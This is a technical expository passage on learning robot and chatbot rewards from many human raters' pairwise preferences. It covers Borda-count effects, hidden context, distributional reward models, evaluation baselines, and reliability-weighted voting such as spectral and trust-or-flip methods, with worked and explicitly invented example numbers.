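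Ranking options by their total wins is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who reintroduced the rule in the eighteenth century. B wins under this rule because everybody ranks B first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Some would call B a sensible compromise, and others would object that A, the majority's choice, should have won. That dispute belongs with the discussion of other rules for setting a shared reward.

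Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry. Zermelo and several later discoverers assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had produced the data, but the equation holds without that assumption, so it still describes the fit when the raters disagree.

### The choice of questions changes the answer

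If the same 100 raters compare A with B in 80% of the questions and each of the other two pairs in 10%, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, −0.29 for B and −1.54 for C, so the robot does A. The highest reward shifts from B to A once more than half of the questions compare A with B. B leads when the questions are split evenly among the pairs because every rater prefers it to C, and those comparisons count for less when fewer questions include C.

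Halpern and colleagues state their result in terms of how the pairs are sampled. If the software draws both members of each pair from the same distribution, the pooled reward ranks an option by the chance that a random rater prefers it to an option drawn from that distribution. The distribution is therefore part of the voting rule, though whoever chose it probably did so for efficiency.

Small changes in how often each option is drawn for comparison can change which one gets the highest pooled reward. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups judging options A, B and C. The first group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average. If C makes up 2% of the draws and A and B share the rest equally, the pooled reward is highest for B. At 4%, it is highest for A. Such a small change matters here because A and B are nearly tied, but the effect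 persists even with unlimited data.

They found something similar using real opinions. From a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car, the researchers estimated rewards for three political groupings and worked out which answer a pooled fit would prefer. With even sampling, the pooled fit preferred an answer that none of the groupings put first. A moderate change in the sampling made it prefer a different answer. The researchers calculated the comparisons rather than collecting them from people.

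In the usual training loop, the segments come from the robot's current behaviour, and the software may then favour pairs on which its reward models' predictions differ. Both affect the mix of questions. If our robot learns early on not to do C, later questions will mostly compare A with B, and the pooled reward could switch from favouring B to favouring A even if no rater changes their mind.

Recordings of a robot also contain many clips that are nearly the same. Suppose the software has three clips of A, three of B and one of C, and draws pairs evenly from the seven. A then ranks first, although B ranked first when there was one clip of each. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses this weakness by weighting each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies nearest to it, so that options close to many others count for less. This keeps the rewards stable when near-copies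 are added, but somebody has to decide how to measure the distance between two options. That choice matters for robot clips because two handovers with almost identical joint angles may differ in whether the gripper touches the person.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward function. This includes the rater's identity, which accounts for disagreement between people, as well as their tiredness, their reading of the instructions and their random slips.

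They proved that, whatever the hidden context is, the pooled reward orders the options by their Borda count. The proof has these conditions:

- The number of comparisons is unlimited, and every pair is equally likely to come up.
- The hidden context is a fresh random draw for each comparison, so no kind of rater gets a special set of questions.
- The reward function can give each option any value at all, independently of the others.

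A standard penalty on large rewards doesn't change the order. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem to whole segments of behaviour. Real robot training doesn't strictly satisfy the last condition, because a segment's return is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and similar steps recur in many segments.

The pooled reward doesn't generally track the group's average reward, because the Borda count discards how strongly people feel. An error-free rater adds to an option's score only the fraction of the other options that they rank below it, regardless of how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need it need it badly. A chatbot trained on the pooled reward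 learns to mention the grant less.

It would be natural to conclude that pooling simply follows the majority, but they also give a case where the pooled reward departs from the majority and the average at once:

| Option | Value to the raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
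| c | 2 for everybody | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The 60% who value a at 10 all value b at 3. So 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Ranking by majority preference or by average value gives the order a, b, c, but the pooled reward ranks b first.

No formula can recover the raters' average preference from their pooled answers alone. Suppose half the raters in one group think option b is 3 points better than option a, and the other half think it is 1 point worse. On average, b is better by 1 point. In a second group, half think b is 1 point better and half think it is 3 points worse, so on average a is better by 1 point. If no rater makes an error, both groups split 50:50, and a method that uses only the answers cannot distinguish them. Recovering the average requires more information, such as several answers known to come from the same person or, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment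 with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes, the time each answer took.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule that lets a broadly acceptable option beat a popular one also gives raters a reason to lie. In the earlier example, A's 60 supporters could claim to prefer C to B. The totals would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so the robot would do A.

### One rater with two favourites, or two raters with one each

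*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates something else that pooling loses. One person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A server picks one of them at random, offers that person two coffees at random temperatures, and records which coffee was preferred but not who chose it.

A single person who liked only hot and iced coffee would always choose either one over lukewarm, so the fitted model would give lukewarm a low reward. If one rater loves hot coffee and another loves iced, the first prefers lukewarm to iced and the second prefers lukewarm to hot. If they answer equally often and make no errors, each of the three pairs splits 50:50 and all three temperatures get the same reward. In the researchers' simulation, which had a continuous range of temperatures and 32,768 comparisons, the model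 learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

A repeat of the test used a language model and two simulated raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The model trained on their combined answers wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater preferred. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

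If the pooled reward is flat, a small change in the mix of raters can make it favour the middle option. Shirali and colleagues add a third group to a similar example, with all three groups the same size. One group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another has the reverse tastes, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the pooled reward ranks medium first.

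This problem arises only if people prefer the middle option to each other's favourite. Suppose one rater wants the robot to pass a chair on the left and the other wants it to pass on the right. Both think driving into the chair is the worst option, so that option loses every comparison and gets the lowest pooled reward. Pooling rewards is safer in this respect than averaging the two raters' steering commands, which would send the robot into the chair.

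### Learning a spread of rewards

A single number can't show whether an option has a middling reward because everyone finds it middling or because people are split over it. The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a spread of possible rewards. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

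$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network learns both outputs by making the recorded answers as probable as possible. A second version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced reward values. The spread is meant to represent disagreement, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it doesn't disappear as data accumulates.

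The mean-and-deviation version of the method can match our 60/40 group's shares of 60%, 60% and 100% as closely as we like, which no single-number reward can. To do so, it has to give B and C narrow spreads, with B a little above C, and give A a very wide spread centred above both. A has the highest mean, but a rule that ranks options by the lower end of their spreads would choose B. The engineer can see that A is controversial and that someone has to decide between A and B.

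Siththaranjan and colleagues also define r², the share of the variation in reward across a set of comparisons that comes from differences between options. The rest comes from hidden context. They tested it on pairs of chatbot responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no record of which criterion was used for each pair. A language model had relabelled half of the human data so that the topic wouldn't reveal the criterion. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

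They then used the spread to make the model more cautious. They tested it on 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, each paired with one safe response and one harmful one. The ordinary pooled reward scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. The ten-value version did so in 13% when it scored each response by the bottom 1% of its spread, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward. The improvement depended on this cautious scoring, because the same model scored the harmful response higher in 32% of cases when it used the mean.

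These tests involved text rather than robots. r² was well below 1 even for data collected with one criterion, so a moderate value doesn't prove that raters have different goals. An engineer also can't tell from the spread whether A is controversial because people want different things or because many of them couldn't see the gripper.

### When is pooling harmless?

Pooling puts options in the right order when raters share a goal, none of them answers in reverse, and the questions are evenly spread. It can also do so when their rewards differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled order matches the order of average rewards if each rater's departure from the average is random noise, drawn independently for each option from the same distribution, and a mild technical condition holds. Momentary lapses of judgement could fit that description, but a preference for clearance doesn't,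 because it consistently raises the reward of every handover in which the robot keeps its distance.

Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, the learned reward also preserves any preference that all raters share. If every rater prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to it, so a wins more comparisons than b. For example, raters who disagree about speed but agree that a robot shouldn't hit people can still teach it not to.

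This guarantee can fail when the reward function has a restricted form, such as the weighted sum of features that many of the simplest robot methods use. Suppose raters compare three handovers with speed and clearance of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Of these raters, 60% value speed and clearance equally, and 40% want the robot to be slow and don't care about clearance. Every pair then splits 60:40 in favour of the faster handover, and the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for speed and 0 for clearance. Both groups would prefer a handover at (0.9, 1.2) to one at (1, 1), the first because the extra clearance outweighs the lost speed and the second because it is slower, but the pooled reward ranks it lower.

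*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that such failures can occur even on pairs the raters did compare. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. The fit has a limited number of parameters, and their values depend mostly on the comparisons that are most common or whose options differ most. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that linear rewards regain the guarantee, under further assumptions, if the comparisons are equally long and point evenly in all directions of the feature space. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead imposes the unanimous and majority preferences as constraints and searches for a linear reward that satisfies them, where one exists. All of these failures are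 constructed examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often a trained robot reward overrides a unanimous group.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that the pooled fit does respect majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. Robot data often meets this condition, with one person judging each pair of clips. But if a hundred pairs of clips all show A against B, and the reward function can't distinguish the clips, a 60:40 split in the labels affects the fit just as if a hundred people had judged one pair.

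Pooling can also be the practical choice when data is scarce. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight collections of real results, from chess games to human votes between chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. Yet in seven of them, a system that gave each competitor a single rating predicted results better than more flexible alternatives. A flexible model needs many results per competitor before its extra accuracy outweighs the errors it makes while learning. A team training a robot with a few hundred comparisons may be in the same position, and could do worse by modelling how raters differ than by ignoring it.

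## How can a group of raters be compared fairly with an ideal one?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using comparisons from hired human raters and, separately, from an ideal rater. On most games, the human answers led to similar or slightly worse play, and 5,500 of them often did about as well as 3,300 ideal ones. The researchers suggested that this might be because raters made mistakes, different raters judged the same run inconsistently, or an uneven pace of work concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behaviour. Better instructions might fix the mistakes, a better way of combining answers the inconsistency, and a stricter schedule the uneven pace. But comparing a human group with an ideal rater can't show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that requires intermediate conditions, each differing from the next in one respect.

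### A ladder of baselines

Suppose seven raters share a goal, and the budget is 1,000 answers. An answer is one rater's response to one pair, and a label is what the software receives for that pair after any voting. The scores below are normalised returns, invented for this example.

| Condition | Source of the reward | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | The task's built-in reward, without raters | 1.00 |
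| Ideal rater | 1,000 error-free answers | 0.92 |
| Best rater in the group | 1,000 answers from the rater whose policy scores highest | 0.85 |
| Weighted rule | The pooled answers, with reliable raters counting for more | 0.80 |
| Pooled labels | 1,000 pairs, with one of the seven raters answering each | 0.70 |
| Majority vote | 143 pairs, with all seven raters answering each | 0.66 |
| Average of individual policies | Seven policies, each using 1,000 answers from a different rater | 0.65 |
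| One fallible rater | 1,000 answers from a rater picked at random | 0.58 |
| One reward per rater | Seven policies, each using 143 answers from a different rater | 0.50 |

The ideal rater makes no errors, so the 0.08 gap between that condition and the true reward comes from having to learn the reward from 1,000 comparisons. The drop from the ideal rater to a fallible one measures the effect of error. That drop is 0.34 for the rater picked here, who happens to be worse than most, so the 0.27 drop for the average of the individual policies is the better estimate. Which rater is picked can matter a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) gave each simulated rater a mistake rate between 0 and 20%, so a single draw could be nearly perfect or quite error-prone.

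The pooled policy scores 0.05 higher than the average individual policy. Each policy uses 1,000 answers, so the gain comes from the diversity of the raters. One person who never notices the gripper teaches the robot a consistent mistake, while the errors of seven people with different blind spots partly cancel out in the fit. Pooling doesn't reduce the number of errors. If everyone is wrong 25% of the time, 1,000 pairs with one answer each will have about 250 wrong labels, whether one person answered or seven did. Diversity can also lower the score if the seven people want different things.

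The weighted rule uses the same answers as the pool, so the 0.10 difference between them measures only the effect of the aggregation rule. Comparing the weighted rule with one fallible rater would mix that effect with the effect of diversity.

In this example, hiring the best rater would have beaten every group rule. But identifying that rater requires training seven policies and scoring them on the true reward, which a real project doesn't have. A group rule that comes close to the best rater without this information is useful, so *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) compared its group labels with those of each group's best member.

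Giving each rater a separate reward scores 0.15 lower than the average individual policy, because each reward is learned from 143 answers instead of 1,000. Separate rewards have no benefit to offset this loss when raters share a goal. If their goals differ, each person may get a robot that suits them better, but a score based on one true reward doesn't measure that improvement.

Researchers also use "oracle" for two different rungs of this ladder. Xue and colleagues use it for the ideal rater, while *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a policy trained on the true reward. The weighted rule in the table is 0.12 short of one oracle and 0.20 short of the other.

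### Majority vote and label budgets

Majority vote gives each pair the label that most of its raters chose. If n raters, an odd number, each err with probability e, and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong label is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

If three raters each make independent errors at a rate of e = 0.25, their majority vote is wrong about 15.6% of the time. All three are wrong in 1.56% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 14.06%. Using more raters per pair reduces this error further, but a fixed number of answers then covers fewer pairs.

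| Raters per pair | Pairs covered by 1,000 answers | Wrong labels | Most information the labels can carry, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 189 |
| 3 | 333 | 16% | 125 |
| 5 | 200 | 10% | 104 |
| 7 | 143 | 7% | 90 |
| 15 | 67 | 2% | 58 |

The last column is the number of pairs multiplied by the information in one label. If a label has error rate e and both answers were equally likely beforehand, it carries 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. Using seven raters per pair produces much more accurate labels but less than half the total information. Part of the loss comes from the vote, which turns a 4–3 split and a 7–0 split into the same label. Fitting the reward to all seven answers would preserve the difference.

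These figures favour asking about each pair once, but they are upper limits. Extra pairs add little if they show nearly the same behaviour, and the software may learn poorly from noisy labels. The four-legged robot in the B-Pref tests, for example, lost about 40% of its score when one label in ten was wrong.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the trade-off on language tasks, using human labels. Their budget of 12,000 answers could label 12,000 texts once or 4,000 texts three times. Labelling once scored higher on every task and with every model. On detecting offensive statements, it averaged 81.5 points against 80.4 for majority vote. They also tried a compromise, labelling 10,000 texts once, training a model, and buying two more answers for each of the 1,000 texts whose labels the model fitted worst. This did about as well as labelling once, or slightly better. A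 robotics team could do the same with suspicious comparisons, but we can't tell from the text results how much it would gain.

Published robot experiments hold different budgets fixed. Chhan and colleagues had every simulated rater label every pair, so a group of 15 gave 15 times as many answers as the ideal rater. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 50 human answers per pair and used the majority label, so the 1,000 labels used for each policy required 50,000 answers. Both designs test how good a group's combined label for a pair is, but not whether a group is a good use of a fixed amount of human time.

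Xue and colleagues drew one of 100 simulated raters for each pair, which keeps the numbers of pairs and answers equal to the ideal rater's. Hosseini and colleagues gave each simulated rater a private set of pairs, which also rules out majority voting because no pair has two answers. In the human study in *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), neither number is equal. An individual reward is learned from at most ten minutes of one person's feedback, while the group rewards use feedback from up to 50 people. Any advantage for the group therefore combines the effects of diversity and much more data.

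### Errors that raters share

The calculation for voting assumes that raters err independently. Suppose each rater is still wrong 25% of the time, but on 15% of the pairs the camera hides the gripper and everyone chooses the worse clip. On the remaining pairs, raters err independently about 12% of the time. A vote of seven is then wrong on 15.4% of pairs, compared with 7% if all errors were independent, and adding raters can't bring the error rate below 15%. Voting can even increase errors, since on a pair that 60% of people get wrong, a vote of seven is wrong 71% of the time.

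Shared instructions and a shared interface can cause such errors too. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if everyone sees the questions in the same order, fatigue makes everyone's answers worse on the same late questions. Randomizing the order and which clip appears on the left makes these errors less alike, but it doesn't help with a bad camera angle or misleading instructions. Simulated raters share only the errors caused by similar clips unless someone programs in others, so simulations tend to overstate how well voting works. The weighted rule that Chhan and colleagues use also assumes independent errors.

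### What should count as a good score?

Normalised return is the usual score, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Suppose a policy trained on the true reward earns 200, 800 and 1,000 points at three checkpoints, and a policy trained on raters' answers earns 100, 600 and 1,000. B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, divides the second policy's final score by the first's, which gives 1.00. Metcalf and colleagues average the ratios over the course of training, which gives 0.75. Only the average reflects the second policy's slower learning.

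A low score can also be misleading if an untrained robot already earns something. If random movement earns 300 points and the true-reward policy earns 1,000, a robot that has learned nothing scores 0.30. Subtracting the random policy's return from both numbers puts it at zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

J is a policy's average true return. A score can exceed 1 because a learned reward can be easier to train on than the built-in one. Ji and Chen included an expert-designed reward as an approximate upper bound, but policies trained on a group's reward exceeded that bound in two of their games.

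A more basic problem with scoring everyone on the true reward is that the ideal rater's answers come from the same reward. By definition, then, the ideal rater is right and any rater with another goal is wrong. Scoring this way is sound when raters share the goal. For example, a robot that has to press a button either presses it or doesn't, and we want to know how much a group's errors interfere with that.

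When the group and the ideal rater have different goals, the choice of score determines in advance which one does better. In the cup handover example, the designers count clearance double, so they prefer the slow handover. Suppose 80% of the robot's future users count speed double instead, and the other 20% agree with the designers. For the 80%, the fast handover has a return of 1.8 and the slow one 1.6. Training on the ideal rater's answers then produces the slow handover, while training on the group's error-free answers produces the fast one.

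| Way of scoring | Slow handover (ideal rater) | Fast handover (group) |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' reward | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| Average of the users' own rewards | 1.62 | 1.68 |
| Share of users who prefer it | 20% | 80% |

When the robot is scored on the designers' reward, the group seems to have taught it badly, even though no rater made a mistake. This scoring also favours methods that overrule dissenters. Hosseini and colleagues, whose method can reverse a rater's answers, warn that this is appropriate only if the raters share an objective. An experiment with a single true reward would never show the harm of overruling raters whose objectives differ.

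The alternative is to score a policy by how well it serves the raters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated user their own reward, then reported the mean satisfaction, the mean among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. These are measures of social welfare, and they can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives seven people a satisfaction of 0.9 and three people 0.2, while another gives all ten 0.65. The first has the higher mean, at 0.69, but the second is better for the worst-off 30%, who get 0.65 instead of 0.2.

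We can't calculate these numbers for real people, but we can show them two finished policies and ask which they prefer. The judges should come from the same population as the people who trained the policies but not be the same people, because asking those who trained one policy would favour it. With 100 judges, a 60% preference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so detecting small differences takes hundreds of judges.

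### How fallible should simulated raters be?

Published error rates for human raters vary widely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistakes on 5% to 10% of labels. In *MENTOR* (2024), people disagreed with scripted labels 10% to 20% of the time on simulated tasks. Chhan and colleagues cite a human range of 12% to 37% from an earlier study and gave most of their simulated raters error rates between 15% and 40%. Kim and colleagues tested two noise levels, which changed 16% and 28% of labels. In all these figures, any difference from a reference label counts as an error, so the human rates may include some differences of taste.

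Part of the variation comes from the questions, since raters make more errors on pairs with similar returns. Readers therefore learn little from β unless they also know the gaps in return. Chhan and colleagues handled this well by running the training loop with an ideal rater, keeping the pairs the loop selected, and measuring every simulated rater's error rate on those pairs.

Where the errors fall also matters. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) found that existing methods did much worse when simulated raters made errors comparing similar segments, as people are likely to do. A simulation that spreads the same number of errors evenly over all pairs could rank the methods differently. B-Pref's raters have one fault each, but in a realistic group each rater needs several faults, in amounts that differ between raters.

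### Asking every group the same questions

Because the questions depend on what the robot has learned, raters who give different answers are soon asked different questions. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, the human and ideal raters saw the same pairs only in the first round, so the researchers added a separate test using only those pairs. Without this test, a difference in the final policies could come from the answers, the questions, or both.

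The method of choosing pairs can affect the result. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports faster learning when the software queried a simulated crowd about the actions with the highest uncertainty. But with crowd-sourced human labels, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested learned a better reward from selected questions than from random ones. A selection rule developed with an ideal rater may therefore give that rater an advantage. The rule selects pairs on which the reward models disagree, and in a group with mixed goals, those may be pairs that no single reward can fit.

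One solution is to give every condition the same fixed set of pairs. This isolates the effect of the answers, but it prevents raters from correcting behavior the robot learns later, which is why the Pong player in the 2017 experiments failed. Another is to let each condition choose its own pairs using the same rule and schedule, which tests the whole system. A thorough study would do both and include random selection of pairs as a check.

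### How many runs are enough?

Reinforcement learning gives different results from different random starting points. Xue and colleagues ran each condition five times, while Lee and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues mostly used ten runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±0.50 with three runs, ±0.25 with five, ±0.14 with ten and ±0.09 with twenty. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 between two conditions with 80% probability takes about 63 runs per condition, or fewer if the runs are in matched pairs.

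Readers also need to know what the error bars show. A standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, while a standard error describes uncertainty about their mean and is smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of runs. For example, ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.20 have a standard error of about 0.06.

Dropping extreme runs reduces the influence of luck but can hide failures. Lee and colleagues reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, with 95% intervals. Chhan and colleagues dropped the best two and worst two of ten runs. Suppose the ten scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The middle six average 0.85, while all ten average 0.74. If pooled answers occasionally make training collapse, dropping the two lowest scores hides the most important part of the result.

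If researchers repeat the training with the same seven raters, the results apply only to those seven. To draw conclusions about groups in general, they also have to sample new groups. Kim and colleagues sampled three sets of user preferences, which still leaves wide uncertainty. Chhan and colleagues compared labels across 100 random groups of each size, but trained policies with only two groups, chosen for how much the weighted rule was expected to help.

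### A protocol

The design below uses groups of seven raters and 1,000 answers per condition, except that each individual baseline gets 1,000 answers from its own rater.

1. Decide whether the raters are meant to share a goal, and choose the score before collecting any answers. For a shared goal, use the true reward, with a random policy at 0 and a policy trained on the true reward at 1. For differing goals, use the satisfaction of people who gave no training answers, and report the mean and the worst-off separately.
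2. Run a pilot in which about 20 people each compare 50 pairs, then see ten of them again with left and right swapped. Measure how often people depart from the true reward, contradict themselves and make the same errors as each other, and how these rates change as the clips become more alike. Build simulated raters that match.
3. Draw 20 groups of seven from this simulated population. Choose the settings of every algorithm on other groups, so that nobody tunes a method to the test.
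4. Assemble 1,000 pairs for each group from recordings of an untrained robot, a robot trained with an ideal rater and a robot trained with pooled answers. Have all seven raters answer every pair, in a different random order for each rater. Seven people could do this in 50 to 83 minutes each, plus breaks, at three to five seconds an answer.
5. Build all the conditions in the ladder from these 7,000 answers and the ideal rater's 1,000. Test the weighted rule on the same answers as the pool, and again on the same answers as majority vote if the rule needs several answers per pair. Add a majority vote over all 1,000 pairs, and state that it uses seven times the budget.
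6. Train every condition with the same network, number of training steps and random starting points.
7. Repeat the ideal, individual, pooled and weighted conditions in a live loop, with the same selection rule and schedule for each. Record the error rate and the typical gap in return on the pairs that each condition selected.
8. For each group, calculate the differences between neighbouring conditions, then give the average difference and its 95% interval across the 20 groups. Plot every run, including those that collapsed.
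9. Repeat the ideal, pooled and weighted conditions with human raters in the group. Have at least 100 other people compare the finished policies side by side, without telling them which is which, and publish every answer with an anonymous rater number so that others can test new rules on the same data.

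## How are raters weighted when they share a goal but differ in reliability?

Suppose five raters compare the same pairs of clips. One errs 5% of the time, the other four each err 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong on about 20% of pairs, four times as often as the most reliable rater alone.

A weighted vote avoids this. If e is a rater's error rate, the best weight for that rater's vote is

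$$w = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The careful rater gets a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and each careless rater gets log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The four careless raters have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can't outvote the careful one, and the group's error rate falls to 5%. Eight careless raters would all have to agree to overrule the careful one.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both segments are equally likely to be better before anyone answers, an answer from a rater with error rate e multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen segment by (1 − e)/e. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the weighted vote always picks the more probable answer. A rater who guesses has a weight of log 1 = 0, and one who is wrong 90% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so their vote counts for the segment they rejected.

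In the Bradley–Terry model, β already weights raters by reliability. When two segments differ in return by ΔR, the log-odds that a rater picks the better one are βΔR, so doubling a rater's β doubles the weight of their answer.

### Estimating error rates without true answers

In a real project, nobody knows the raters' error rates because nobody has the true answers to check against. But raters with independent errors agree more than chance would predict only because each tends to be right, so how often they agree shows how reliable they are.

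If we score each answer +1 for the left clip and −1 for the right, with the sides shuffled, the average product of two raters' answers is (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. The careful rater has 1 − 2e = 0.9 and each careless rater has 0.2. The average product is 0.18 for the careful rater and a careless one, who agree 59% of the time, and 0.04 for two careless raters, who agree 52% of the time. From these averages alone, we can calculate the square of the careful rater's 1 − 2e as 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, so 1 − 2e is 0.9 and the error rate is 5%.

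The square root could also be −0.9. If all five raters reversed all their answers, each pair would still agree just as often, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong. We have to make an assumption, usually that most raters do better than chance.

Chhan and colleagues use a spectral method that Parisi and colleagues published in 2014 for combining the outputs of several classifiers. It handles all the raters at once:

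1. Every rater answers every pair in a batch.
2. The software calculates the covariance of each two raters' answers, which is large when they tend to agree, and puts the results in a square table.
3. It finds the table's leading eigenvector. This is a list of one number per rater, chosen so that the products of those numbers reproduce the table as closely as possible, up to a common scale.
4. It uses these numbers as weights and gives each pair the label with the larger weighted vote.

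If errors are independent, the weights are roughly proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is a rater's error rate. That is close to the log-odds rule for error rates near 50%, but it gives very accurate raters too little weight. In our group, the careful rater would have a weight of 0.9 and the other four a combined weight of 0.8, so the careful rater could just outvote the other four.

In small groups, the diagonal of the table can distort the weights. It holds each rater's covariance with themselves, which is always 1 here and contains no information about reliability. If we leave it in, the leading eigenvector gives the careful rater only 1.7 times the weight of a careless one, and the weighted vote is identical to a majority vote. Replacing the diagonal with values that fit the rest of the table restores the ratio of 4.5.

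An older approach, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces to Dawid and Skene in 1979, alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each rater's reliability. It starts from the majority labels, measures how often each rater disagrees with them, uses those rates to weight the votes, and repeats. The method has to keep a probability for each possible label instead of choosing one. In our group, the careful rater disagrees with the majority 19% of the time and the others 30%, and if the method chose a single label each time, weights based on those rates would just reproduce the majority's labels. Keeping probabilities lets the careful rater overrule a three-to-one vote after one more round.

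Weights estimated from only a few answers can also overstate a rater's reliability. A rater who makes no mistakes in ten answers has an observed error rate of zero and would get an infinite weight. *Active Query Selection* avoids this by starting from a prior belief about each rater's reliability and updating it as answers arrive. Its simulated raters judge single actions by a game character as right or wrong. If a rater is right with probability C, each favourable verdict multiplies the action's probability by C/(1 − C), and the logarithm of this factor is the log-odds weight.

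### The spectral method on simulated robots

Chhan and colleagues simulated raters who shared one true reward but differed in β, short-sightedness and rate of slips, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. They drew 100 random groups at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 raters) and compared spectral labelling with majority vote on pairs from a two-legged walking task. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority vote in about 90% of groups, and nearly always more accurate than the best individual rater. The advantage over majority vote was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points. It grew with the spread of the raters' error rates, as expected, because equally reliable raters should get equal weights.

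They then trained simulated robots on three locomotion tasks, using labels from two groups of 15 raters. Reliability varied widely in one group, so its spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than its majority labels. Robots trained on that group's spectral labels earned higher returns than those trained on its majority labels in all three tasks, and came close to those trained by the ideal rater on the two-legged and four-legged walkers. In the other group, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, and the returns differed less.

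Chhan and colleagues believe the 4-point gain compounds, because a better reward early in training gives raters better behaviour to compare later. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the groups were hand-picked and runs were dropped. The method also takes a lot of labelling, because every rater has to judge every pair.

### Trust, ignore or flip

TriTrust-PBRL, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, doesn't need two raters to judge the same pair. It measures each rater against a reward learned from everyone. Rater k has a single number αₖ, and the chance that they prefer segment 2 is

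$$P_k(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k \Delta R}}$$

where ΔR is the learned return of segment 2 minus that of segment 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model with αₖ in place of β, except that the software learns αₖ along with the reward and αₖ can be negative.

To see how α moves, let y be 1 if the rater chose segment 2 and 0 otherwise, and write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope of the loss with respect to α is the sum, over that rater's answers, of

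$$\big[\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R$$

and training moves α in the opposite direction. Take pairs where ΔR = 2, and start at α = 0, where the model predicts 50:50. An answer for segment 2 contributes (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so α rises. An answer for segment 1 contributes +1, so α falls. Raters who usually agree with the learned reward therefore end up with a positive α, and raters who usually disagree with it end up with a negative one.

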